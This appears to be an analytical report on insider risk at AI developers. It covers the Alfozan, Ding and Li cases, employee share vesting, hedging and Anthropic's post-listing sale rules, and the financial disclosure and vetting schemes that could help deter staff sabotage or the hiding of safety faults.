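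OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan*. The alleged target was executives' remarks, which could still be very valuable to a competitor, an investor or a government negotiating with the company.

### The offer from Saudi Arabia

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 on a salary of $385,000, with a share grant worth $2.2 million. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about an AI initiative starting in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly urged him to join it.

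Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* gives the most detail about a May 2026 exchange between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family. The royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100", meaning he fully agreed. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly said he would stay until his stock vested.

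Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) says CNBC described Alfozan as a venture partner at a Saudi venture capital firm. Venture partners typically help such firms find or assess investments, often alongside other work. The firm lists a Saudi prince as a fellow partner, and CNBC did not report any accusation against the prince.

Such a role creates a conflict of interest even if the person holding it behaves well. An engineer who hears that OpenAI is about to enter a market could steer the firm away from investing in a start-up that OpenAI will soon compete with. The firm would avoid a loss without anyone trading OpenAI shares. Rules on declaring outside work exist partly to let an employer decide whether to allow such a role and what to keep the person away from.

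Prosecutors also cite his interest in OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia. According to Antena 3, he repeatedly used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to search for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September. The minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco that month.

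Much of this could be innocent. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known in Saudi technology circles, so there were ordinary reasons for Saudi officials to talk to him and for him to be curious about their visit. His one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October is also ambiguous, because he had a three-month-old son and was about to start two months of parental leave. His lawyer said the ticket was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The notes that investigators say they found are harder to explain, because they suggest that he planned to retrieve the devices before leaving the company.

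### The defence and the court rulings

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His first lawyer, William Pernik, stressed that prosecutors had charged him under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). His current lawyer, David Rizk, argued in November that Alfozan had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had let investigators examine his phone. Antena 3 reports that the defence portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

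The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true because, to prove the federal crime of trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show more than possession. They must also show that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and that he intended to harm the owner or knew the owner would be harmed. No one has publicly established that the Saudi government directed the engineer or received any recordings.

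The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, had kept Alfozan in jail in October because he might flee. On 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan had to pay half of the bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the court's district. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

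The trial may not establish Alfozan's motive, even if he is convicted. The recording charge covers anyone who intentionally uses a device to intercept a private conversation, whatever the purpose, so a jury could convict him without deciding whether he wanted to help Saudi Arabia, improve his prospects in a new job or satisfy his curiosity.

### Linwei Ding's outside companies

The case of Ding, a former Google software engineer, is better evidence about outside ventures because a jury has reached a verdict. In *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced his first indictment, on four counts of stealing trade secrets, and accused him of secretly working for two technology companies in China. The department said he had taken more than 500 confidential files.

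The March 2024 indictment alleged that he began copying files in May 2022. Around June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at one of the companies, and by May 2023 he had founded and was running the other. He may therefore have started copying before he had a firm offer. He could have been gathering material to win a job, or the talks may have begun earlier than the records show.

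The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) later announced a new indictment that replaced the first. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage, the more serious offence, requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it.

A founder like Ding holds something close to an adverse position. The stake in the new company may gain value when the old employer loses its lead, but it is not publicly traded or held through a broker. A ban on buying puts or shorting the employer's shares would not cover it. The founder also has more influence over the payoff than a put holder does, because the founder can use any material taken from the employer.

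Such a founder will usually gain more from theft than from sabotage. Suppose an engineer owns 40% of a start-up worth $20 million, a stake of $8 million. If copied designs save the start-up two years of work and raise its value by half, the engineer gains $4 million. If the engineer instead delays the employer's next product by a month, the start-up's value might rise by only 1%, because customers have other suppliers and the employer soon recovers. The engineer would then gain $80,000, one-fiftieth as much. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the employer may not notice it, whereas a failed product gives the employer a reason to investigate.

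The comparison changes if the start-up and the employer are competing for the same contract. Suppose the contract would bring the start-up $10 million in profit, and a missed deadline at the employer would raise the start-up's chance of winning it from 20% to 50%. The start-up's expected profit would rise by $3 million, and the engineer's share of that would be $1.2 million, which would make sabotage a serious temptation. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that employers should worry most about staff with large stakes in small companies that bid against them.

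### Vesting as a reason to stay

Employers spread share grants over several years partly to keep staff from leaving. Alfozan's alleged reply about his stock is an example of this working, even though he had apparently said he would rather be elsewhere.

Suppose a grant of $2.2 million vests evenly over four years, a common arrangement, though not necessarily Alfozan's. It adds $550,000 a year to a salary of $385,000, for a total of $935,000. An outside offer of $600,000 is much worse than staying while the shares are vesting, but much better afterward, when only the salary remains. An employee who would accept the offer at equal pay will therefore wait until the last shares vest.

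Most employees who wait for their shares to vest before leaving do no harm. But an employee who already feels loyal to a future employer still has access to the current employer's systems, and each extra month brings more chances to misuse it. Unvested shares also make employees more careful, since they would lose the shares if dismissed. Whether waiting raises or lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger.

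| What the disloyal employee does | Months of access | Chance of serious misconduct per month | Chance over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves promptly | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Waits for shares, which do not deter misconduct | 24 | 1% | 21% |
| Waits for shares, which deter most misconduct | 24 | 0.2% | 5% |

In this example, the shares cut the monthly risk by four-fifths, but the employer is still worse off than if the employee had left immediately. The employer would break even only if the monthly risk fell to about 0.04%. But the example covers only employees who are already disloyal. A company with few of them may be better off accepting the extra risk to keep everyone else.

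The deterrent is also weaker for an employee who is about to leave. Halfway through the four years, $1.1 million of the grant remains unvested. An employee who intends to stay to the end would lose all of it if dismissed, but one who intends to resign in a month would lose only that month's instalment, about $46,000, because resigning forfeits the rest anyway. An employee with a new job waiting would also lose little salary, unless the new employer withdrew the offer.

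The loss from being caught, L in the expected-gain formula, therefore falls sharply once someone has decided to leave. The employer may still believe this person has $1.1 million at stake. It can learn otherwise only if the employee reveals the plan to leave, and vesting gives the employee a reason to keep quiet until the next instalment arrives.

### Xuechen Li and the sale of shares

Employees can also reduce what they stand to lose by selling vested shares. In August 2025, xAI sued Li, an engineer, alleging that he took confidential information about its chatbot Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares.

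These are xAI's allegations. The company also sued OpenAI in a separate case, which a federal judge dismissed in June 2026 without allowing another amended complaint. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge found no plausible basis in xAI's complaint for claiming that OpenAI had knowingly acquired or used secrets from former xAI employees. That finding leaves open whether any former employee took something.

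An employee who sells $7 million of shares would no longer lose $700,000 if the company's value fell by 10%, which puts them in nearly the same position as the fully hedged employee described earlier. A seller who is about to join a competitor may be closer to net short, because the new job will probably come with shares that could rise in value if the old employer does badly.

The combination is most worrying in the weeks between the sale and the last day at work, when the employee has full access, no shares left to protect and a future interest in a rival. But it is also very common. People sell shares to buy houses, pay taxes or avoid having all their savings in one company, and people who are leaving have an especially good reason to sell. If a developer treated every such seller as a suspect, most of the suspects would be innocent.

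A large sale is more useful as a reason for a routine check, such as whether the employee still needs access to every project. An unlisted developer would usually know when to make that check, because staff usually need its permission to sell. It would not learn of a put option or an event contract this way.

### From spying and theft to sabotage

These cases are relevant to sabotage partly because an engineer who can open a company's most valuable files may also be able to change them. But many systems separate permission to read a file from permission to alter or delete it, and copying 500 documents requires only read permission. Someone who listens to meetings may have neither permission, and the accusations against Alfozan give almost no indication of whether he could have sabotaged a training run.

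The conflict of interest is also similar, since someone with plans for another job or venture may put those plans ahead of the employer's interests. However, a spy usually needs the employer to keep succeeding. A recorder hidden in an executive meeting room is useful only while the executives have something important to discuss, and sabotage would risk exposing the recorder. A thief who wants to copy a model has a reason to let the employer finish training it first.

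That reason can disappear once the thief has the copy. An engineer who copies a dataset and then corrupts the original gives the new company something its competitor lacks. Backups make this difficult, and neither the charges against Ding nor xAI's reported allegations against Li include such sabotage. Thieves probably cause damage more often by deleting records to hide the theft, but their purpose then is to avoid detection, and the harm to the employer may be small.

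A government that has recruited an insider to steal secrets might later ask for a delay, if it decided that slowing a rival mattered more than learning from it. The insider's own finances would then matter less than the government's instructions. An engineer with a large salary, millions of dollars in unvested shares and no bets against the company would pass almost any check of personal trading.

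## Anthropic's rules for selling staff shares, and pay as a safeguard

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its staff could sell their shares on the open market for the first time. An employee who sells has less to lose if the price later falls. Anthropic lets staff sell only in stages, mainly to prevent insider trading. This also keeps staff exposed to the share price for longer, which should discourage sabotage that would lower it. The rules seem to do much less to deter bets that staff place elsewhere.

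### What staff own

Anthropic and its co-founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Earlier reports give $81.3 billion because they appeared before the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Seven technology companies also bought about $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

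Estimates of what staff own differ. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 of roughly 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million each, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Hill also estimates that about 2,800 hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra estimated that only about 2,800 could hold at least $1 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. Sacra counted only vested equity, which probably explains part of the gap.

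Many Anthropic employees hold options to buy the company's shares at a low fixed price. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* (2026) reports that option holders had potential gains of about $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion, nearly 40%, had not vested and generally depended on the holders staying at the company.

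### When they can sell

Lock-up agreements usually bar staff from selling any shares for three to six months after a listing, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, but Anthropic let everyone except the co-founders sell 10% of theirs on the first day. The final prospectus set the maximum for these first-day sales at 315 million shares, including those of former staff, consultants and non-founder directors (Bercea, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). If that was 10% of their combined holdings, the group owned about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at the offer price.

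Staff can sell a further 35% early in 2027, after Anthropic publishes its full-year 2026 results and its first quarterly results as a listed company. After that, Mint reports, most must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only during a five-day window around each quarter's results. US rules require ordinary employees to wait at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many staff.

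An employee who decides to sell just after a window closes may therefore wait three months for the next window and another two months for the first sale. This makes it hard to sell everything the week before an act of sabotage. But the employee knows when each planned sale will happen, and could delay the sabotage until after the last one.

Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explained that listed companies usually let most staff sell during a set period after each quarter's results, and reserve preset plans for top executives and some finance and legal staff. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the stricter rule would make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive financial information with staff. That could also give more people information they could bet on. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction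 for 2026* (2026) points out that a preset (10b5-1) plan does not stop an employee from trading contracts that bet on when a model will be released.

The seven co-founders face a longer lock-up. Financial Express reports that they may transfer up to 29% of the shares under lock-up from about six months after the listing, and must generally keep the rest until Anthropic publishes its third-quarter results for 2027 or a year has passed. They also sold some shares in the offering. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*, Amodei sold about 3.4 million for $280 million and still held 238.7 million, including some in trusts. That was about 1.4% of his holding, and a 10% fall from the offer price would still have cut the value of the rest by nearly $2 billion.

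Some employees had already sold shares before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of employees with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) describes a second offer in February 2026, worth $5 billion to $6 billion in total. Long-serving staff may therefore depend less on the share price than estimates of their holdings suggest.

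SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, listed in June 2026 and also chose a staggered lock-up. Most earlier shareholders could sell in stages, but Elon Musk may not sell anything for 366 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's co-founders can reduce their holdings sooner than Musk can. However, a lock-up that only restricts sales does not keep shareholders exposed to the share price, because they can cancel that exposure with a hedge unless another rule forbids it.

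### What the law says about hedging

Section 16(c)'s ban on short selling now applies to Anthropic's directors, officers and largest shareholders, but not to its ordinary engineers. Directors and officers must also report their trades publicly, including options trades, generally within two business days. For example, Amodei sold his shares on a Friday and the public could read about it on Monday. Ordinary engineers don't have to file these reports, even if they buy 30,000 puts.

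Now that Anthropic is listed, Item 407(i) of the SEC's Regulation S-K should require it to disclose its hedging policies from its first election of directors. Item 408(b) requires listed companies to publish their insider-trading policies each year. Outsiders should therefore be able to read Anthropic's policies during 2027, but neither rule requires the company to forbid hedging.

Bercea and Financial Express describe the prospectus's selling schedule in detail but do not mention any terms on hedging, short sales, other derivatives or prediction markets. Such terms may still exist. Underwriters commonly forbid shareholders under a lock-up to hedge the locked shares, because hedging would defeat the lock-up's purpose. Such a ban normally ends with the lock-up, which ends by mid-May 2027 for most Anthropic staff.

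Rule 10b5-1 discourages hedging indirectly. It gives people accused of insider trading a defence if they committed to the sale before they learned the inside information. They lose that defence if they open or change a hedging position in the same shares. An employee with a plan to sell 10,000 shares in July who buys puts on 10,000 shares in June could no longer use the plan as a defence if prosecutors questioned the July sale.

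Even if an employee loses the defence, prosecutors would still have to show that the employee traded the puts on confidential information. An event contract on a release date probably does not hedge the shares, so an employee could bet on a delay and keep the defence. Greenip similarly cautioned that having a plan does not automatically free staff from their other compliance duties, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site.

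Company policies can go further than the law. Intelligize found that the construction company Emcor forbids prediction-market trades tied to non-public information, a rule similar to OpenAI's. The gun maker Smith & Wesson forbids any position in a prediction market, event contract or similar instrument connected with the company. Of these rules, only Smith & Wesson's would clearly cover an engineer who bet on a delay using public information and then caused the delay.

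### How selling shares can leave someone net short

Suppose an employee owns 100,000 vested shares, priced at $100 each, and throughout holds puts that give the right to sell 60,000 shares at $100. The employee sells shares at each stage that Anthropic's rules allow, and the price stays at $100 until sabotage pushes it down to $90. The table shows the employee's gain or loss from a fall at each stage, excluding the cost of the puts.

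| Stage | Shares left | Loss on shares | Gain on puts | Net effect of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | −$400,000 |
| After selling 10% | 90,000 | $900,000 | $600,000 | −$300,000 |
| After selling a further 35% | 55,000 | $550,000 | $600,000 | +$50,000 |
| After selling 40,000 more through a plan | 15,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 | +$450,000 |

The employee becomes net short at the third stage without buying more puts, so a compliance officer who approved the puts as a partial hedge at the listing would need to review them after every share sale. An employee who also held 20,000 unvested shares would become net short later. They would still lose $150,000 from the fall at the third stage, and would gain from it only at the fourth, by $250,000.

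The cost of puts makes this less likely at Anthropic. If Hill's estimates are right, the typical employee holds more than $10 million in shares. At the share price on the first day of options trading, $10 million was about 117,000 shares. By the rough formula given earlier, puts on those shares would have cost about $1.1 million a month. Few people would spend that much every month just to stop caring about the share price. An employee who had already sold nine-tenths of the shares would have paid about $110,000 a month.

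Mint reports that staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and that the company gives three for every one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. These employees lose nothing personally if the shares they have given up fall in price. But if the company's match is also in shares, the charity loses up to four times what it loses on the employee's own gift. For someone who cares about the charity, this could be a stronger deterrent to sabotage than owning the shares.

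### Which kinds of pay discourage sabotage

A large shareholding best deters an employee from causing damage that investors would notice. It does almost nothing to deter a short delay that lets the employee profit from an event contract, like the three-day delay in the earlier example.

Vesting can also deter sabotage too small to move the share price, because a dismissed employee loses any unvested shares. This deterrent weakens as the shares vest. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 with a grant that vested over four years would have had no unvested shares left to lose by 2025, unless the company had made further grants. Long-serving staff may also have the widest access. Regular new grants fix this, but they also give people who would rather leave a reason to stay until their shares vest.

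A lock-up keeps staff exposed to the share price for a few months, but an employee caught in sabotage keeps the locked shares unless they forfeit them under some other agreement. A lock-up may even encourage hedging, since someone who is worried about the price and cannot sell has few other ways to protect their savings.

A ban on hedging and short selling bars employees from using those trades to profit from sabotage. It also limits the possible payout, which employees could otherwise increase by making larger trades. With a ban in place, an employer can act without proving sabotage, though it still has to discover the position. If an engineer secretly holds put options on the company, the employer can dismiss the engineer for that alone, even if nobody can tell whether a failed training run was an accident.

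Forfeiture for misconduct could extend the effect of vesting to shares that staff already own. The fully hedged employee in the first example owned $1 million of shares and would lose nothing if sabotage lowered the price by 10%. If the employer could take the shares back after proving sabotage, the employee would lose the remaining $900,000, which the puts would not replace. The net short employee in the expected-gain example had $2 million to lose if caught. Adding $900,000 to that loss would lower the highest chance of detection at which sabotage was still profitable on average from 0.5% to about 0.3%.

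Shares are easier to recover before the employee sells them, so forfeiture and a lock-up work better together. Nasdaq requires listed companies to recover some executive pay after correcting mistakes in their accounts, but that rule does not cover sabotage by ordinary staff. An employer would have to write forfeiture into its own share agreements, define misconduct narrowly, and let a court or arbitrator decide disputed cases. OpenAI's former exit agreements, which put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company, show how an employer can misuse such a power.

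Cash bonuses can counter a bet that shares cannot counter. In the delay example, the engineer's contracts paid $50,000 if the release missed its deadline. A $50,000 bonus for releasing on time would exactly cancel the incentive to file a false test report, because the report would reduce the engineer's expected bonus by as much as it raised the expected payout from the contracts. The engineer could respond by buying more contracts. More seriously, the bonus would also reward testers for ignoring a real fault.

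A bonus paid a year or two later, and lost only for misconduct, avoids that problem because it does not depend on the release date or the share price. But bonuses can cause the grievance they are supposed to prevent, as Duronio's did at UBS. An employer using bonuses as a deterrent should probably make the amount predictable.

### Does ownership change how people behave?

Some evidence suggests that it does, although none concerns sabotage directly. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic, because they knew how much leaving would cost them. Benson sells services to people with such shares, and staff may also have stayed because they liked the work or believed in the company. Still, tens of millions of dollars very likely had some effect.

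*Worker Responses to Shirking Under Shared Capitalism* (Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, 2008) used surveys of US workers to study how people respond to colleagues who are not doing their jobs. Workers whose pay depended partly on the company's results, through shares or profit-sharing, were more likely to say they would do something about it. If the same is true of sabotage, staff ownership may help mainly by giving hundreds of colleagues a financial reason to speak up, more than by deterring the saboteur. However, people do not always act as they say they would in surveys, and a lazy colleague is much easier to recognise than one who has quietly corrupted a dataset.

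Insiders use hedges when they can. Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001) studied US insiders who used two kinds of contract to protect themselves against a fall in their own company's shares. Most were senior, and the contracts covered more than a third of their holdings on average. They had given up much of their exposure to the share price while still appearing to own all their shares. The study is evidence that ownership figures can mislead, but it does not show that the hedgers then treated their companies worse.

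### Shares as a reason to hide safety problems

An employee who wants the share price to stay high has a reason not to sabotage the company, but also a reason to keep quiet about anything that would lower the price. At an AI developer, that could include evidence that a model is dangerous. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic's IPO filing warns that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could insure against. The blog thezvi, which read the filing closely, argued that the company was still playing down the danger.

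Research on accounting fraud suggests that this is a real concern. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that US companies granted ordinary staff more options during periods when they were misreporting their finances. Among those companies, the ones that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. This is what one would expect if the options kept staff quiet, but the study cannot prove that they did, since companies differ in many other ways.

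A common reply is that shareholders should want to hear about a problem early, because hiding it makes the eventual loss worse. This is true of people who intend to keep their shares. Suppose reporting a fault now would lower the share price by 5%, while hiding it creates a 20% chance of an accident within a year that would halve the price. Hiding the fault would then lower the price by 10% on average, so an employee who will keep every share loses less by reporting it.

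The result changes for an employee who will sell 80% of the shares before any accident is likely. Hiding the fault costs this employee an average of 2% of the original holding, while reporting it costs 5%. With these figures, anyone who expects to sell more than half their shares before an accident is likely loses less by hiding the fault. The size of the shareholding therefore matters less than how soon the employee plans to sell.

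Anthropic's sale rules stop an employee who discovers a fault from rushing to sell, because a new plan must wait for the next window and then, for many staff, another 60 days. But sales already in a plan go ahead, and so does the large sale that staff can make after the 2026 results. Someone with a large sale due in three weeks has a reason to delay reporting the fault by a month. The law offers some protection. Rule 10b5-1 also requires people to act in good faith towards their plans, and the SEC has said that improperly influencing the timing of company announcements to make a planned sale more profitable can breach that duty. But it would be hard to prove that an engineer deliberately took too long over a test.

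Longer holding periods would reduce both this temptation and the motive for sabotage. An employee who has fully hedged their shares has less reason to protect the company from harm, but also loses no money on them by reporting a fault that will upset investors. A developer could get the same candour without hedging, for example by sending reports of serious faults to people who own none of its shares. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could receive these reports if they have no financial interest in it.

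A developer could also pay the people who test and approve its models mostly in cash, defer part of that pay for several years, and withhold the deferred part only for misconduct. They would then have little to gain from hiding a fault. But because they would own fewer shares, they would also be less deterred from sabotage serious enough to move the share price, so they would still need limits on puts and short sales. The change would hardly affect protection against bets on a short delay, because even a large shareholding does little to discourage them.

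## Financial disclosure rules in finance and government

A developer that forbids its staff to bet against it still has to find out whether they do. Investment firms and government agencies have faced similar problems for decades, because their staff can also profit from what they know or decide at work. An AI developer could adapt parts of the resulting rules, although regulators did not design them to prevent sabotage.

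### Trading records at investment firms

An investment adviser's employee who learns that a client is about to buy a large number of shares could buy some first and profit when the client's order pushes up the price. Rule 204A-1 (SEC, 2011) therefore makes advisers collect trading records from their "access persons", mainly staff who can see confidential information about clients' trades or who help to make recommendations. *Investment Adviser Codes of Ethics* (SEC, 2004), which introduced the rule, explains that technical and clerical staff can also be access persons, and that a firm with strict controls on information may have fewer access persons.

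A new access person has 10 days to list the securities they own and the accounts that hold them, and must do so again at least once a year. They must also report their trades within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Securities owned by close relatives in the same household normally count as the access person's own. The rule exempts investments that offer little chance of abuse, such as US government bonds and most mutual funds. The firm's chief compliance officer or a delegate reads the reports.

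The rule requires advance approval only for shares in an initial public offering or a private sale. But many firms also require approval, called pre-clearance, for other personal trades. They bar staff from trading the securities of companies on a restricted list, and some assign research on a company only to analysts whose holdings create no conflict. The SEC urged firms to consider all these measures. It also told reviewers to investigate anyone whose personal trades are profitable much more often than the trades they make for clients.

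Quarterly reports are too slow to stop most sabotage for profit. An access person who trades on 1 January need not report it until 30 April. Duronio bought his last puts on 1 March 2002, and they expired on 15 March. Even if this rule had existed then and covered him, his report would have been due more than six weeks after the puts expired.

The rule also covers only securities. A put option on a share is a security, but an event contract on a release date probably is not. An employer that copied the rule word for word would therefore miss event contracts, the bets best suited to profiting from a short delay.

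Employees can also leave a trade out of a report. FINRA's *3210. Accounts At Other Broker-Dealers and Financial Institutions* makes this harder by letting the employer get records from the broker. The rule applies to people who work for US brokerage firms, which regulate themselves through FINRA. They need their employer's written consent before they open a trading account elsewhere, and new staff have 30 days to get consent for accounts they already have. They must also tell the other broker where they work. If that broker belongs to FINRA, it must send the employer copies of the account's statements on request. The rule normally treats a spouse's or dependent child's account as the employee's own, unless the employee shows that they neither control the account nor benefit from it.

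These copies help only if somebody reads them carefully, and FINRA says the rule does not specify what the employer must look for. An AI developer would also lack a brokerage firm's right to demand them, so it would have to require staff to authorise their brokers to send copies. An employee could avoid this by not mentioning an account.

### Security clearances

A US security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4, set the criteria. They also apply to "sensitive positions", in which someone could harm national security even without seeing classified information. An AI developer could likewise define sensitive roles by the damage a person in them could do.

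Applicants answer a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers. Trained officials then weigh the results under 13 guidelines and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Guideline F, on finances, covers unpaid debts, tax offences, gambling losses and wealth the person cannot explain. Its premise is that financially overextended people are at greater risk of having to do something illegal for money. Unexplained wealth is a concern because a foreign government may already be paying the person. Debts from illness, divorce or redundancy count for less if the person has dealt with them responsibly.

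Guideline L covers outside work, paid or unpaid, for foreign governments, companies or individuals. Guideline B covers foreign contacts and investments that could divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure. If Alfozan had held a security clearance, he would probably have had to declare his reported role at a Saudi venture capital firm, and investigators would have had an obvious reason to ask about his alleged messages with a Saudi royal.

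The government can refuse or revoke a clearance, or grant it with conditions such as extra monitoring, limited access or regular financial statements. Disputed cases can take a long time. DOHA, the Defense Department's office for clearance hearings, describes a woman who applied in August 2022 and did not receive the government's statement of its financial concerns until December 2023. The government eventually refused her a clearance.

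Officials used to rely on reviews every few years to learn of new problems, but automated checks now search records between reviews. Tully Legal's *How to Avoid Jeopardizing Your Security Clearance*, an undated page from a law firm that advertises for security clearance cases, says these checks cover about 2.3 million people. It also says that Guideline F leads to more refusals and revocations than any other guideline.

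These checks might not find an adverse position. Guideline F is about debt, dishonesty and unexplained wealth, so an engineer with no debts and 30,000 put options on the employer's shares could pass it easily.

### Officials with a stake in the outcome

The conflict-of-interest law for US officials is closer to the problem of sabotage, because it concerns people who can influence outcomes that affect their own finances. Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to participate personally and substantially in a government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Prosecutors do not have to show that the employee made a bad decision or gained anything.

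The interests of the official's spouse, minor child or business partner also count, as do those of an outside organisation that employs the official or is negotiating a job with them. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that an interest disqualifies an official only if it has a close causal link to the matter. An official who owned or had shorted shares in a chip maker could not decide whether to give the company a contract, but could still work on highway safety.

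Officials who have a financial interest in a matter can stay out of it, which is called recusal, or sell the asset. If the government requires the sale, they can sometimes defer the tax. They can also disclose the interest and ask for a waiver. The official responsible for their appointment may grant one in advance, after deciding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work.

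Senior officials file public reports of their holdings and must report most share trades within 45 days. Many less senior staff in sensitive jobs file confidential reports instead. Ethics officers compare the holdings with each person's duties. An AI developer needs to make the same comparison, because a list of trades does not show which investments the employee could influence.

### Do the rules catch or deter anyone?

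Disclosure has exposed some questionable trading. Journalists used the annual disclosure forms of Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, who ran two regional Federal Reserve banks, to report on trades the two men made in 2020, when the Federal Reserve was supporting financial markets. Both announced in September 2021 that they were leaving, with Rosengren citing ill health. The Federal Reserve then barred senior officials from buying individual shares and required advance notice of other trades. But the 2020 trades became public because both men had reported them, and someone planning sabotage would be less likely to do so.

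Deterrence is harder to measure. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, counts two prosecutions under section 208 in the 2026 fiscal year. The number may be low because ethics officers resolve most conflicts before anyone breaks the law, or because most offences go unnoticed.

Cases of spies who needed money provide some support for financial checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was in debt when he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He later paid $540,000 in cash for a house, which should have been a warning sign for someone on a government salary. But he explained his wealth by saying his wife's family was rich, passed two polygraph tests and avoided arrest for almost nine years.

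Many people have debts and almost none of them spy, so cases like his do not show how well debt predicts spying. Suppose one in 100,000 people with clearances starts spying each year, and those in serious debt are ten times as likely to do so. Then only one in 10,000 of those in serious debt would start spying each year. An employer might reasonably offer them help or ask them a few questions, but it would be wrong to treat them as suspects.

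The link between debt and sabotage is probably weaker, because most known saboteurs wanted revenge. Financial checks may also be less informative at a rich AI developer. If Hill's estimates are right, nearly all of Anthropic's staff hold more than $1 million in equity. Serious debt is probably rare among them, and an expensive house would not be suspicious. An extra $37,500, the profit from the delay bet described earlier, would probably go unnoticed. Someone who has borrowed heavily against their shares could still get into financial trouble if the price fell.

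### The 2026 proposal to vet staff at AI companies

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposed adapting government background checks for staff with access to sensitive AI work. The agenda drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important priorities.

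Under the proposal, investigators could look beyond the usual criminal records and past jobs to a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. The result would determine which systems the person could use, and the company would repeat the checks periodically and whenever the person's access changed significantly. The government could extend formal clearances to AI researchers or run selected checks without granting a clearance.

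Gekker and colleagues support the proposal with examples of espionage, theft and infiltration, such as Ding's theft from Google and North Korean operatives who got US technology jobs with stolen identities. Better identity checks should help against the use of stolen identities. Neither example shows that vetting would find a long-serving employee who had bet against the company. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for firms that sell AI security services. That is a reason for caution about several of its recommendations, but the paper does not list vetting among those that help their businesses.

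Just Security's 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum in June listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies could support willing AI companies. The article recommends matching the depth of each check to the harm the person could cause. Most staff would need only basic screening. People who use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would answer questions about their foreign ties. The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face checks based on SEAD 4, including checks of their finances.

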